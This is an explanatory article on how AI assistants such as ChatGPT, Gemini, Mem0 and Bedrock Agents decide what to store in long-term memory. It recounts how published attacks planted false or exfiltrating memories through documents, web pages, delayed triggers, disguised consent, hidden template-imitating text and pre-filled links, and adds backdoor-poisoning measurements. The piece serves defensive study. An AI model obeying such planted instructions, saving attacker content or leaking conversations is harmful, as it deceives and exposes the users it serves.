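# Memory extraction in AI assistants as a filter and as a target of attack

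## How an assistant decides what to remember

Memory extraction is the step in which an AI assistant selects information from a conversation to save for later ones. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write by continuing the text they are given. A model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, and it can use information about a particular user only if that information is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Developers therefore give the assistant a memory store, a set of saved entries that are mostly one sentence each. The surrounding software copies these entries into the context window in later conversations.

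Usually, a language model called the extraction model reads the conversation and decides what to store, update or delete. It may be the model that chats with the user, or a separate call. Much of the text that passes through a conversation comes from strangers, because assistants open web pages, summarize emails and read documents. The extraction model is meant for note-taking, but it is also the first filter between this untrusted text and permanent memory. A sentence that gets past it can affect the assistant's answers for months.

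*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the memory software of the same name, argues that longer context windows only postpone the need for selective memory. Months of conversation outgrow any window, and people change the subject. For example, a user might mention that she is vegetarian, spend hours on programming questions, and then ask what to cook. Models also make poorer use of text that lies far back, and long contexts cost money. On LoCoMo, a test set of ten long conversations averaging some 26,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), Mem0 reduced a conversation to about 7,000 tokens of stored entries. Giving the model the complete conversation still produced better answers, so selection made answers worse even without an attack.

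### Two designs

In ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, the chat model did its own extraction. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on a security researcher's blog, describes a tool named "bio" that the researcher found in ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. A tool is a function that the model invokes by writing a call in a set format, which ordinary software then executes. When the researcher asked ChatGPT to remember that he liked cookies, the model called the tool, a "Memory updated" notice appeared with the answer, and the fact was added to a dated list at the end of the system prompt, where the model would find it in later chats. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's history of the feature, this design relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip in July.

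Mem0 handles memory outside the chat, so the chat model does not have to decide what to store or retrieve. According to Mem0's overview, the application sends Mem0 the latest messages after an exchange, and Mem0 processes them with its own model. Before the next answer, the application searches the stored memories and adds the relevant ones to the prompt.

An attacker faces different obstacles in the two designs. In the ChatGPT design, text on a web page has to get the chat model to make a tool call it would not otherwise have made. A pipeline extracts whatever seems worth keeping from the text an application sends it, so hostile text doesn't need to contain a command, only something that looks worth keeping. But that text may never reach the pipeline. An application typically sends Mem0 the user's message and the assistant's reply, so a claim on a web page reaches Mem0 only if the reply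 repeats it or the application sends the page itself.

### The Mem0 pipeline, step by step

The 2025 paper divides the work into an extraction phase and an update phase. Extraction begins when a new pair of messages arrives. The software assembles a prompt

P = (S, the m messages before the new pair, the new pair)

where S is a summary of the whole conversation, which a separate process refreshes in the background. In their experiments Chhikara and colleagues set m to ten and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every call. The extraction model turns P into a set of candidate memories, short statements that it proposes but that the software has not yet saved. These should come from the new pair alone; the summary and the older messages are there so that the model can make sense of it.

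In the update phase, the software processes the candidates one at a time. It computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and fetches the ten nearest stored entries. The model then receives a second prompt containing the candidate and those entries, and chooses one of four operations: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP (no change). Chhikara and colleagues left this choice to the model's reasoning and used no separate classifier.

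Pseudocode in the paper's appendix gives the order of the tests. If nothing in the store resembles the candidate, the operation is ADD. If the candidate contradicts an entry, the operation is DELETE, which removes the entry but, oddly, does not save the candidate. If the candidate enriches an entry, the operation is UPDATE, though the new text replaces the old only when it contains more information. In every other case, the store is unchanged.

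*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train such a memory manager, includes an update prompt adapted from Mem0's. In the prompt's examples, small differences in wording change what the manager should do. "Loves to play cricket with friends" should replace "User likes to play cricket" because it has more detail, but "Likes cheese pizza" should stay unchanged when the new information is "Loves cheese pizza". If the new information is "Dislikes cheese pizza", the manager should delete "Loves cheese pizza" and put nothing in its place. The prompt reserves UPDATE for information that is "totally different" from what is stored on the same matter, and DELETE for information that contradicts an entry, so a model could reasonably treat a change of address as either.

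The choice among the four operations depends on novelty, detail and contradiction, not on whether a statement is true or who made it. Mem0's second call therefore keeps the store consistent with the latest thing anyone said. It does not act as a vetting judge, which is a second language-model call that accepts or rejects a candidate memory before the software saves it.

### One conversation through the pipeline

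Suppose a user's store holds three entries: "Works as a nurse", "Plays tennis" and "Loves coffee". She writes that she has just moved to Leeds, that she now plays tennis on Tuesdays with her sister, that she can no longer stand coffee, and that nursing is as tiring as ever. The assistant replies, and the extraction model draws four candidate memories from the exchange. Because the store has only three entries, the search for the ten nearest returns all of them for every candidate, and the model given the second prompt has to work out which ones matter.

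| Candidate memory | Entry that bears on it | Operation | Effect on the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Leeds | None | ADD | A new entry appears |
| Plays tennis on Tuesdays with her sister | Plays tennis | UPDATE | The longer sentence overwrites the shorter one |
| Dislikes coffee | Loves coffee | DELETE | The old entry disappears |
| Works as a nurse | Works as a nurse | NOOP | Nothing changes |

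Afterwards the store again holds three entries, about nursing, tennis and Leeds. It holds nothing about coffee if the model follows the pseudocode exactly. Real models do not always do so. In the traces that Yan and colleagues published, the manager issued an ADD for the new fact after its deletions.

Those traces also show the operations going wrong with no attacker present. In one, a man named Andrew, whose store already recorded that he had adopted a dog called Buddy, said he had named his new puppy Scout. The untrained manager treated the second dog as contradicting the first. It deleted the entries about Buddy's adoption and their walks together, and added one about Scout. In a second trace, a woman named Joanna, who liked turtles and was allergic to most reptiles and furry animals, said she could not have turtles and had turned out to be allergic to cockroaches too. The manager deleted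 three true entries, including the one about her general allergy, and added a narrower one.

Yan and colleagues worked with open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind commercial assistants, and two traces are too few to show how often this happens. They do show that when an extraction model can update and delete entries, the store can lose truths as well as gain falsehoods, simply because the model takes a new statement for a contradiction. An attacker could therefore make an assistant forget a user's allergy without planting a false entry. Under the pseudocode's rules, a claim that contradicted the allergy would delete the existing entry and not be saved itself, leaving nothing in the store for the user to notice. The Embrace The Red post reports that an injected prompt could likewise make ChatGPT's memory tool erase every saved memory.

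Yan and colleagues then trained the manager by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when another model answered a question correctly from the resulting store. The trained version merged Buddy and Scout into one entry and kept Joanna's fondness for turtles alongside her allergy. Better judgement helps with honest conversations, but the reward measured only whether answers were correct on such conversations, so there is no particular reason to expect the manager to resist a speaker who means to deceive.

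### What has changed since

Neither system works this way by default any longer. Mem0 replaced its algorithm in April 2026 (Mem0, *The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm*, 2026), both on its hosted service and in its open-source package. According to Mem0's *Open Source* migration guide, the software now starts by fetching the ten most closely related entries. It then makes a single model call to extract all distinct new facts, and includes those entries so that the model does not repeat them. Finally, it removes exact duplicates and stores the rest. It no longer uses the second prompt or updates and deletes entries automatically. An application can still correct or remove an entry, but only by issuing an explicit command.

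When the user in the example moves house again, the store will hold both addresses with some indication of time, and the search step is supposed to rank the current one higher. Mem0's Platform migration guide reports that the new algorithm raised the LoCoMo score from 71.4 to 91.6 and cut extraction time from about two seconds to one. These are the company's own figures, and because it also overhauled search in the same release, they do not show how much dropping the update step contributed.

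Judging from the design, the change prevents a misled extraction model from destroying a true entry, but the model can still add a false one. Because search favours current information, the new false entry may rank above the older true one. According to the guide, Mem0 also now stores facts stated by the assistant "with equal weight", where it used to ignore many of them. This is meant to let Mem0 remember, for example, a flight that the assistant booked. But assistants also restate the contents of web pages and emails in their replies, so material from those sources can enter memory too. Developers can also bypass the filter entirely with a setting, documented on Mem0's *Add Memories* reference page, that stores each message word for word without calling the extraction model.

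Other designs replace old facts without deleting them. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes the company's memory service, in which a newer fact supersedes an older one on the same topic and comes up first in searches, but the service keeps the old version. The graph-based variant in the original Mem0 paper similarly marked outdated relationships as invalid instead of removing them.

OpenAI has taken the opposite approach. In April 2025 it added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds memories from a user's past chats without being asked to remember anything. On June 4, 2026, it began rolling out a version that takes over as the main memory system, starting with paying users in the United States. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026) reproduces the announcement from that day. OpenAI said that entries in the old list went stale and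 could contradict one another, which is roughly what Mem0 now accepts on purpose. The new process updates memories over time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" automatically becomes a statement that the user went.

By mid-2026, the pipeline that used to rewrite memories no longer did, while ChatGPT had gone from waiting for a cue to rewriting its memories continually. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* help page, users can switch back to the older ChatGPT design, called "legacy saved memories," where the setting exists.

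That page also lists what memory can draw on: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The last item is important because anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in their inbox, and the page doesn't specify whether the background process treats a stranger's email differently from the user's own words. Bad entries are probably also harder to notice now. The old tool displayed a notice when it saved something, while the new system has a summary page that the user must open and that, according to OpenAI, may omit details. To remove the information fully, the user must delete both the memory and the chat, file or other source it came from.

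### Four ways a write can start

Because products will keep changing, it helps to have a classification that does not depend on any one of them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with tools, and sorts their memory writes by what triggers each write and what determines its content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
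|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something | The command itself |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any incoming text that the model judges to fit the policy, such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement |
| Summarization | The session ends or the context window fills up | The summarizing prompt and the model's sense of what is important |
| Task turned into procedure | A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user, or a success | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable |

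Dash and colleagues describe the explicit instruction as a direct write, because the agent stores what the command specifies. The other channels are inferred writes, in which the model decides what to keep. The channel depends on the request, whatever the agent ends up storing, so a user who asks an agent outright to turn a finished job into a procedure is giving an explicit instruction.

ChatGPT's saved memories feature relied mostly on explicit instructions, though the model also saved some memories without being asked. Mem0 is closest to the standing policy, but its policy is in the extraction prompt rather than the chat model's system prompt. Dreaming resembles summarization, but it runs in the background across many chats and can run before a chat ends.

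Attackers can use the inferred channels in ways that a filter for suspicious commands would not cover. If the policy is vague, the model decides what counts as relevant, and an attacker can write text to fit that judgment. Summarization tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim that appears in several places is more likely to be kept. Outside text also fills the context window, which gives its author some influence over when summarization happens. Procedures are the most dangerous target because the agent follows them rather than only consulting them. Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research that refines its procedures with use, counts every run that ends without an error as confirmation, so each such run can reinforce a planted step.

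### What an attack needs

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that the assistant reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. It works because a language model receives the user's request and that content as one sequence, and nothing in the sequence's structure separates instructions from material to read. On its own, the attack lasts only as long as the hostile text stays in the context window. Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into the memory store, where a single successful write may be enough to affect later conversations. An attacker can do this through indirect prompt injection or with a plain false statement that contains no instruction.

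Dash and colleagues separate strong-signal attacks, which contain a visible command to remember something, from weak-signal attacks, which read like ordinary facts and in isolation may look no different from them. They assume the attacker can only place text where the assistant will come across it. He cannot read or edit the memory store, change the system prompt, or pose as the user.

Three things must then happen. The extraction model has to write the attacker's content, or something close to it, into the store. In a later conversation the software has to retrieve the entry. And the entry, once retrieved, has to change what the assistant says or does. Each can fail separately, so the chance that the whole attack works is a product:

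P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieval, given the write) × P(effect, given retrieval)

If an attacker's content is stored in 80 per cent of attempts, the software retrieves it for half of the relevant later questions, and the assistant acts on it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time. How much retrieval limits the attack depends on the design. ChatGPT's original feature put saved memories straight into the system prompt, so an entry was likely to be present whatever the user asked about. In Mem0, an entry must resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it. An attack that deletes memories doesn't depend on retrieval, because the harm comes from the assistant lacking the deleted information.

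Published figures measure different parts of this chain. The write success rate is the share of attempts that end with the attacker's content stored, and some papers call it injection success or attack success. The end-to-end success rate is the share of later test queries on which the assistant acts on the poisoned entry. In the example, the write success rate is 80 per cent, and the end-to-end rate is 20 per cent over all attempts or 25 per cent counting only successful writes. Dash and colleagues list retrieval and influence among the attacker's objectives, but they formally define an attack as successful once the store contains the target content or a paraphrase of it. A defence at the extraction step directly affects only the write, but an entry that is never stored cannot be retrieved or influence the assistant.

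The information available to such a defence about a candidate memory depends partly on how the extraction model words it. Mem0's overview gives the example of a message, "I prefer aisle seats", which is stored as "User prefers aisle seats". The entry could read the same if the extraction model had taken the preference from an email that the assistant had just summarized. A record of the entry's provenance, meaning whether it came from a source such as the user, an email or a web page, would distinguish the two cases, but Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism for tracking provenance in current systems. An application can attach its own labels to the entries it sends to Mem0. ChatGPT can list sources beneath a personalized answer, including a connected email, though OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor behind the response.

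## How published exploits got through the extraction step

By May 2024, a month after ChatGPT's memory appeared, a security researcher had reported a way to write to it from outside. Similar reports on other products followed. In these reports, researchers show that a write can happen, normally on a test account, but seldom count how often it fails. However, the reports cover assistants that people use, and they record how the vendors responded.

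### ChatGPT in 2024: documents, images and web pages

Johann Rehberger, the researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, planted false memories in ChatGPT partly through a new feature that brought Google Drive and OneDrive files into a chat. He wrote instructions as a bulleted list in a Google Doc. When a conversation referred to the document, ChatGPT saved each bullet as a separate memory and used the false entries in a later chat. Instructions in an uploaded image also worked. In both cases the chat model itself triggered the write by calling the memory tool, because it treated a command in the document or image as a command from the user.

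Attacks through web pages were harder. ChatGPT fetched a page from Rehberger's server but did not call the memory tool. He at first suspected that OpenAI had added a hard rule to the surrounding software, blocking tool calls in any conversation that had taken in web content. Rewording the page could not have bypassed such a rule, because it would depend only on where text came from. Further testing ruled out this explanation. The save went through two or three times when the page tied it to making an image, which ChatGPT did more readily. It also occasionally worked when the page postponed the save to a later message.

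Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had a second model checking queries or responses for instructions. If so, a separate check protected ChatGPT's memory within weeks of launch, and clever wording got past it. This is hard to confirm from outside, because extra training of the chat model could have produced the same refusals.

Rehberger found no comparable protection for documents or images. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed, because a false entry affects every conversation that follows. He recommended several measures that do not depend on the content of the hostile text. The software should stop calling tools automatically once outside text has entered the chat, ask the user before deleting all memories, and limit how many entries it adds at one time, since he had managed to add dozens at once.

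### SpAIware: OpenAI closes the exit

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a use of the technique that Rehberger had held back. He combined the memory write with an older flaw that let data leak out through images. An injected instruction makes ChatGPT include an image in its answer. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains pieces of the conversation, so the app sends that text to the attacker when it tries to display the image.

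OpenAI had known of this leak since April 2023. In December 2023 it introduced url_safe, a check for whether a link or image is safe to display. Each app had to run the check itself, but only the web version did. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the macOS and Android apps released in 2024 had the same flaw.

Without memory, the leak ended with the conversation. Rehberger's web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to attach such an image, which could be invisible, to its answers. From then on, the macOS app sent the attacker everything the user typed and ChatGPT replied, in that chat and all later ones. He reported the whole chain in June 2024. The text on his page stopped working in July, so something had changed on OpenAI's side, but he found other text that worked.

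OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the app, and Rehberger published on September 20. The fix stopped the app from sending data through images, but Rehberger stated that a website or document could still store arbitrary memories. Fixing the leak first is defensible because stolen conversations are worse than a false note about cookies, and software can check outgoing addresses far more reliably than a model can infer intent. But poisoned entries stay in memory, where an attacker could use them with the next leak someone discovers.

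### Gemini in 2025: a write that waited for a reply

Google's Gemini had a stronger safeguard when Rehberger tested it in the autumn of 2024. Its memory feature was then available only to paying Gemini Advanced subscribers. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains that Gemini generally refused to call sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted data. The memory tool seemed to be one of these, so a document could not simply instruct Gemini to save a memory.

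Rehberger therefore designed his document to delay the save. It was a harmless text about Albert Einstein with instructions at the beginning. When the user uploaded it and asked for a summary, the instructions caused Gemini to include a request to save certain facts if the user answered with one of a few everyday words, and to end the summary with a question that invited such an answer. When the user answered, Gemini called the memory tool and stored a false nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. Rehberger then asked how old he was, and Gemini gave the false age.

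As in ChatGPT, the chat model made this write decision, but Google's safeguard applied only when Gemini read untrusted text. One turn later, the newest message came from the user and the instruction was part of Gemini's earlier answer, so nothing appeared to come from an outside source. A rule based on a text's source gives little protection if the record of that source is lost when the model paraphrases the text.

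Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024, more than a year after he first reported the delaying technique. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low, but left open the possibility that the product team would fix it. The attack requires the user to open a malicious document and continue the conversation, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory. However, users routinely answer a chatbot's friendly questions. Techzine reports that Google had countered an earlier use of the technique by restricting the links Gemini could display, then took no further action because there was no longer a known way to extract the data. OpenAI had made the same choice with SpAIware.

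Google later strengthened its defenses. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that the delayed technique no longer worked in any of the tests the security company ran on Gemini's voice assistant in 2025. From trial and error, SafeBreach's researcher inferred that a new check compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission for the action. In the company's earlier research, delayed instructions had triggered Gemini's other tools but had never produced a lasting memory, which suggested that memory also had extra protection.

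He got past the check by having Gemini ask for permission in a form the user would not take in, next to a harmless question the user would answer. The hostile text arrived in a messaging app notification, and Gemini saved a false name. If his inference is right, the check had access to both sides of the exchange, which gave it more information than the memory entry alone. It still failed because the transcript recorded Gemini's output but not what the user had understood.

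SafeBreach reported the attacks on August 17, 2025. On November 14, Google confirmed that it had mitigated them by improving its content classifier, a model that labels text as harmless or suspicious. SafeBreach gives no figures on how well the classifier detects attacks that use new wording.

### Amazon Bedrock Agents: the session summary as target

In ChatGPT and Gemini, the model that wrote to memory also talked to the user, who had a chance of noticing something odd. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published on October 9, 2025 by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, demonstrates an attack on a design in which a separate call writes to memory after the conversation has ended.

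Amazon Bedrock Agents is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building agents. Of the four write channels, its memory feature uses summarization. When a session closes or times out, the service gives a language model the conversation and a prompt to summarize it. It stores the summary under the user's identifier, and the developer can choose to keep it for up to 365 days. In later sessions, the service inserts the summary into the orchestration prompt, which contains the instructions the agent uses to plan its work.

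Unit 42 built a travel assistant that could read web pages and book, look up and cancel trips. The team used AWS's default orchestration and session summary templates unchanged and ran the agent on Amazon Nova Premier v1. Each user had a separate memory. The team did not turn on Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for harmful content and prompt attacks.

The default summary template requires at least two topics, the user's goals and the assistant's actions. It places the conversation, along with the results of tool calls, between a pair of tags. If the agent has read a web page, the page's text, including any parts the user never saw, is therefore in the same block as the user's words. This text was the only part of the prompt an outsider could influence.

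The team's test page was a guide to American national parks with hidden text below the visible part. The hidden text imitated the template's tags, so that some of it appeared to be part of the developer's instructions rather than the conversation. It also contained an invented exchange between user and assistant that repeated the same demands. When the user asked the agent to look at the guide, the agent answered only about parks. The team had written the hidden text for the summarizing call, and it was irrelevant to the user's question.

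After the session, the summary listed the real goals and actions, along with the attacker's instructions under a made-up topic. Bedrock stored every topic in the summary. Several days later, the user came back to book a flight. The agent booked it and, in the background, requested a web address on the attacker's server with the booking details encoded in the address.

The template separated instructions from data with ordinary text, which an attacker could imitate inside the data. It also required the model never to forget any detail of the conversation, so leaving out the suspicious passage would have broken its instructions. It contained no warning that some of the conversation might come from untrusted sources.

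Unit 42 showed the work to Amazon before publication. Amazon's representatives welcomed it but said that existing features easily mitigate such concerns and that Guardrails, with its prompt-attack policy, is effective protection. AWS also pointed to the default pre-processing prompt, an optional step in which a model checks whether input is safe to process. Unit 42 agreed that the fault was not in the Bedrock platform and that these protections can mitigate this attack.

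The article reports no test with the protections switched on, so their strength against a reworded page is unproven, and Palo Alto Networks itself sells filters of the same type. The pre-processing prompt may not stop this attack because, according to the article, it evaluates the user's input. That input was a harmless request to read a travel guide, and the hostile text arrived later through a tool.

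### ChatGPT's separate browsing model

OpenAI meanwhile had tried to solve the browsing problem by having a separate model read web pages. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, reports that ChatGPT passed pages to a language model that identified itself as SearchGPT and had no access to the user's memories or conversation. In one test, the researchers had a stored memory requesting emojis in every answer, but the answers from SearchGPT didn't include them. Tenable found SearchGPT extremely easy to manipulate, but in theory this should not have put memories at risk, because SearchGPT had no access to them and so could not leak or change them.

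SearchGPT's output still went into the conversation, where ChatGPT read it. Tenable placed instructions in a comment under a blog post, so an attacker would not need their own website. When a user asked for a summary of the post, SearchGPT followed the comment and ended its summary with instructions for ChatGPT. ChatGPT found these in its own side of the conversation and followed them. A bug in how the ChatGPT website displayed text could hide them from the user.

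The researchers used this route to get ChatGPT to call its memory tool and save an entry that the user wanted every response to leak private information. The url_safe check should have blocked the leak, but Tenable found that it approved all addresses on Microsoft's Bing search engine, including links that redirect to other sites. Tenable used those links to get data out. Poisoned memories could again leak data, about a year after OpenAI had blocked the method that SpAIware used.

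OpenAI's isolation limited what the browsing model could read but not what it could pass on to ChatGPT, where the text looked like something the assistant had written. Rehberger had exploited much the same weakness in Gemini, using a document whose summary carried the attacker's instructions past a safeguard aimed at untrusted data.

It is unclear how much of this OpenAI has fixed. In its formal notice on the memory write, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, Tenable records that it sent OpenAI a full report on December 30, 2024, and asked for a status update six times between January and March 2025. The notice lists no solution. In *HackedGPT*, Tenable reports that it worked with OpenAI to fix some of its seven findings and that several of its attacks still worked on GPT-5. However, most of the research and the published demonstration of the memory write used the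 older GPT-4o.

According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI also normally prevented ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that used Connectors, ChatGPT's links to services such as Gmail. This source restriction was similar to what Rehberger had recommended in 2024. The attack in *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, got around it with a file that the user shared with ChatGPT. Instructions in the file put rules into memory telling ChatGPT to read an email from the attacker each time the user sent a message and to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) reports that Radware notified OpenAI in September 2025 and that OpenAI fixed the flaws in mid-December.

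Some attacks write to memory without going through the extraction model. LayerX, a browser-security company, described one in which a forged web request used the victim's existing login to inject instructions directly into ChatGPT's memory. A better extraction model would not have stopped this attack, because that kind of flaw has to be fixed with ordinary web security.

### Companies that plant recommendations

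Up to this point the people writing to memory were researchers, but Microsoft (2026) found businesses doing it to the public. On February 10, 2026, its security researchers reported finding 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of AI-related links seen in email traffic. The prompts tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor.

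For convenience, most large assistants accept a web address that already contains a message to the assistant. A company using this method puts such an address behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". When a visitor clicks it, the assistant opens with a message that tells it to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the messages contained entire passages of marketing copy. Website owners could generate the buttons with ready-made software packages and plugins.

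When an attack uses a pre-filled link, the chat model decides whether to save, but saving is hard to call a mistake. The message arrives through the same channel as the user's own messages and contains an explicit request to remember something, which is what the feature is for. Dash and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot pose as the user, but a pre-filled link makes this possible. Provenance tracking would not help if the system recorded the source as "user", so the defence has to come earlier, when a click on someone else's page becomes a message from the user.

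Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes how ChatGPT used to send the message in a link's ?q= parameter automatically when the page loaded. Tenable reported this on April 15, 2025. OpenAI said on April 30 that a fix had reached everyone, but Tenable found on May 6 that the problem persisted. On July 11, OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic sending. These use a browser signal that indicates whether the request came from another website. A user who has to press the send key can read the message first, though someone who has just asked for a summary may not bother.

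Microsoft counted attempts. Its post does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the entry, and it notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft also found that every prompt contained a command such as "remember", but this may reflect how it searched. The search queries it offers customers look for such words. If its researchers found their own examples in a similar way, they would have missed any company that planted a plain factual claim without a command.

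The entries can make other attacks easier, even if they look trivial beside stolen conversations. Microsoft points out that many of the sites involved have comment sections or forums. An assistant that has learned to treat a site as authoritative may also trust what strangers post there, and Tenable had put its instructions in a comment section.

### What is known of the products now

The ChatGPT attacks all predate the background memory system that OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026, so they do not show whether that system resists them. For users who switch back to the older list of saved memories, Tenable's notice still lists no fix for the attack that writes to memory through the browsing model. Under the new system, hostile text may only need to remain in a chat that the background process later reads.

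False memories could also be harder to remove. According to OpenAI's help page, turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it on again, so a false memory could presumably come back. Temporary chats do not create or update memories, so they are a sensible place to open a doubtful document, as long as the user does not save the chat afterwards. Memory can now draw on connected apps, so the separation between memory and Connectors that SecurityWeek described appears not to exist in its old form.

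In its latest published statement on Gemini, from November 2025, Google said its improved classifier mitigates the attacks SafeBreach reported. AWS treats the Bedrock case as a configuration issue. It mentioned no change to the default summary template in its reply, so protection depends on whether each developer turns on the optional features.

The safeguards Microsoft lists for Copilot include filters for known attack patterns, a separation of user instructions from external content, and a page where users can view and delete saved memories. In multiple cases, Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft does not explain in the post whether Copilot treats a pre-filled message as the user's instruction or as external content, which is the key distinction for promotional links.

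### Commands to save and text judged worth saving

Nearly all of these were strong-signal attacks, in which the model carried out a planted command, even when the command reached it through a summary or a second model. The Bedrock case is the closest to the other kind, in which a model saves a plain statement because it seems worth keeping. The service was going to write a summary anyway, so the page did not need to include an instruction to save anything. Its content only had to seem to belong in the summary, and the template made this easier by requiring every detail. However, the hidden text still contained instructions.

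Researchers had good reason to use commands in their exploits, because ChatGPT's first memory feature responded mainly to strong cues and a command makes for a clear demonstration. Their choice does not show that plain statements are harmless, and it makes published exploits a poor guide to weak-signal attacks on assistants that extract memories without being asked. Most of the evidence on how readily models store false facts has to come from laboratory work such as *Hidden in Memory*, which plants fabricated facts about the user through documents, web pages and code repositories.

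| What led to the write | Case | How the text arrived | What decided to write | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to save | ChatGPT, May 2024 (Embrace The Red) | Connected document, image, web page | Chat model | Closed the report as a model safety issue; partial protection for web pages only |
| Command to save | ChatGPT for macOS, September 2024 (Embrace The Red) | Web page or document | Chat model | Closed the leak, not the write |
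| Command to save, triggered by a later reply | Gemini, reported December 2024 (Embrace The Red) | Uploaded document | Chat model | Rated the risk low; had blocked the delayed technique by the time of SafeBreach's 2025 tests |
| Command to save, with disguised consent | Gemini voice assistant, reported August 2025 (SafeBreach) | Message notification | Chat model, behind an added check | Improved its content classifier |
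| Command to save, passed on by the browsing model | ChatGPT, published November 2025 (Tenable) | Comment on a web page | Chat model | Fixed some findings; no solution listed for the memory write |
| Command to save | ChatGPT, published January 2026 (Radware) | Shared file | Chat model | Fixed in December 2025 |
| Command to save, in the user's own message box | Several assistants, February 2026 (Microsoft) | Pre-filled link | Chat model | OpenAI limited automatic sending in 2025; Microsoft added safeguards to Copilot |
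| Planted text judged to belong in a summary, helped by instructions | Bedrock Agents, October 2025 (Palo Alto Networks) | Web page | Separate summarizing call | Pointed to optional protections |
| No judgement by a model | ChatGPT (LayerX) | Forged web request | None | No response published with the disclosure |

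## The case for relying on the extraction model

A developer who wants to keep poisoned entries out of memory can improve the extraction model, add a vetting judge after it, or decide what to store based on the text's source instead of its content. Improving the extraction model adds the least overhead, since the assistant already runs it and it already discards most of the text. The product exploits prove that hostile text can get past this model, but they provide little evidence of how much it stops.

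The extraction model may stop many attacks. When the software saves a message word for word, the attacker controls every character of the stored entry. An extraction model reduces that control by dropping what seems irrelevant, splitting the rest into short entries and rewording them. Developers added this step to keep the memory store small and useful, not to keep attackers out, but it may still defeat an attack that depends on exact wording.

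### How extraction breaks older attacks

In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on three agents: a personal assistant, a medical adviser and a financial analyst. They gave each agent 2,000 harmless memories, so that a poisoned entry had to compete with ordinary ones, and set aside 100 test questions. Each agent ran on plain storage, which saves messages verbatim, and on three systems that select what to keep. A-Mem uses a language model to tag and summarize notes, and it links related ones. LangMem, part of the LangChain toolkit for building agents, converts conversations into structured records. Mem0, tested in its older version, extracted facts and then updated the store.

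The attacks plant a backdoor made up of a payload, which is the false or harmful content, and a trigger, which is an unusual phrase. The attacker wants the entry to stay unused until a question contains the trigger, and then to determine the answer. Wang and colleagues count a write as successful if both the payload and the trigger end up in the store. They count the whole attack as successful on a question if the question contains the trigger and the agent's answer follows the payload.

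They first tried two existing attacks. AgentPoison searches for a trigger that will make the software retrieve the poisoned entry, and attaches that trigger to the payload. MINJA plants chains of reasoning through conversation, each written to lead to a wrong answer to a particular question. It has no general trigger. Each cell gives the figures for the personal, medical and financial agents, in that order.

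| Storage | AgentPoison: write success | AgentPoison: end-to-end | MINJA: write success | MINJA: end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.51, 0.43 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.45, 0.06, 0.29 |
| A-Mem | 0.87, 0.12, 0.32 | 0.31, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.72, 0.44, 0.63 | 0.26, 0.11, 0.17 |
| LangMem | 0.63, 0.79, 0.46 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.27, 0.78, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.01 |
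| Mem0 | 0.57, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.53 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.14 |

AgentPoison lost almost all of its effect on Mem0, although Mem0 had no instructions to look for attacks. Wang and colleagues give three reasons. AgentPoison's trigger is unrelated in meaning to the payload, so the extraction model may drop it as noise. If the model keeps both, it may store them as two separate facts, and a question containing the trigger then retrieves the wrong one. Or the model may reword the trigger, which weakens the match between the stored entry and the later question. MINJA fails for similar reasons, because the model discards some reasoning steps or spreads them over several entries.

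Splitting and rewording probably explain LangMem's results. With LangMem, AgentPoison's write success rate on the medical agent was 0.79, but the agent never followed the payload, although both parts were usually somewhere in the store. Extraction can therefore protect an assistant even when the write success rate is high.

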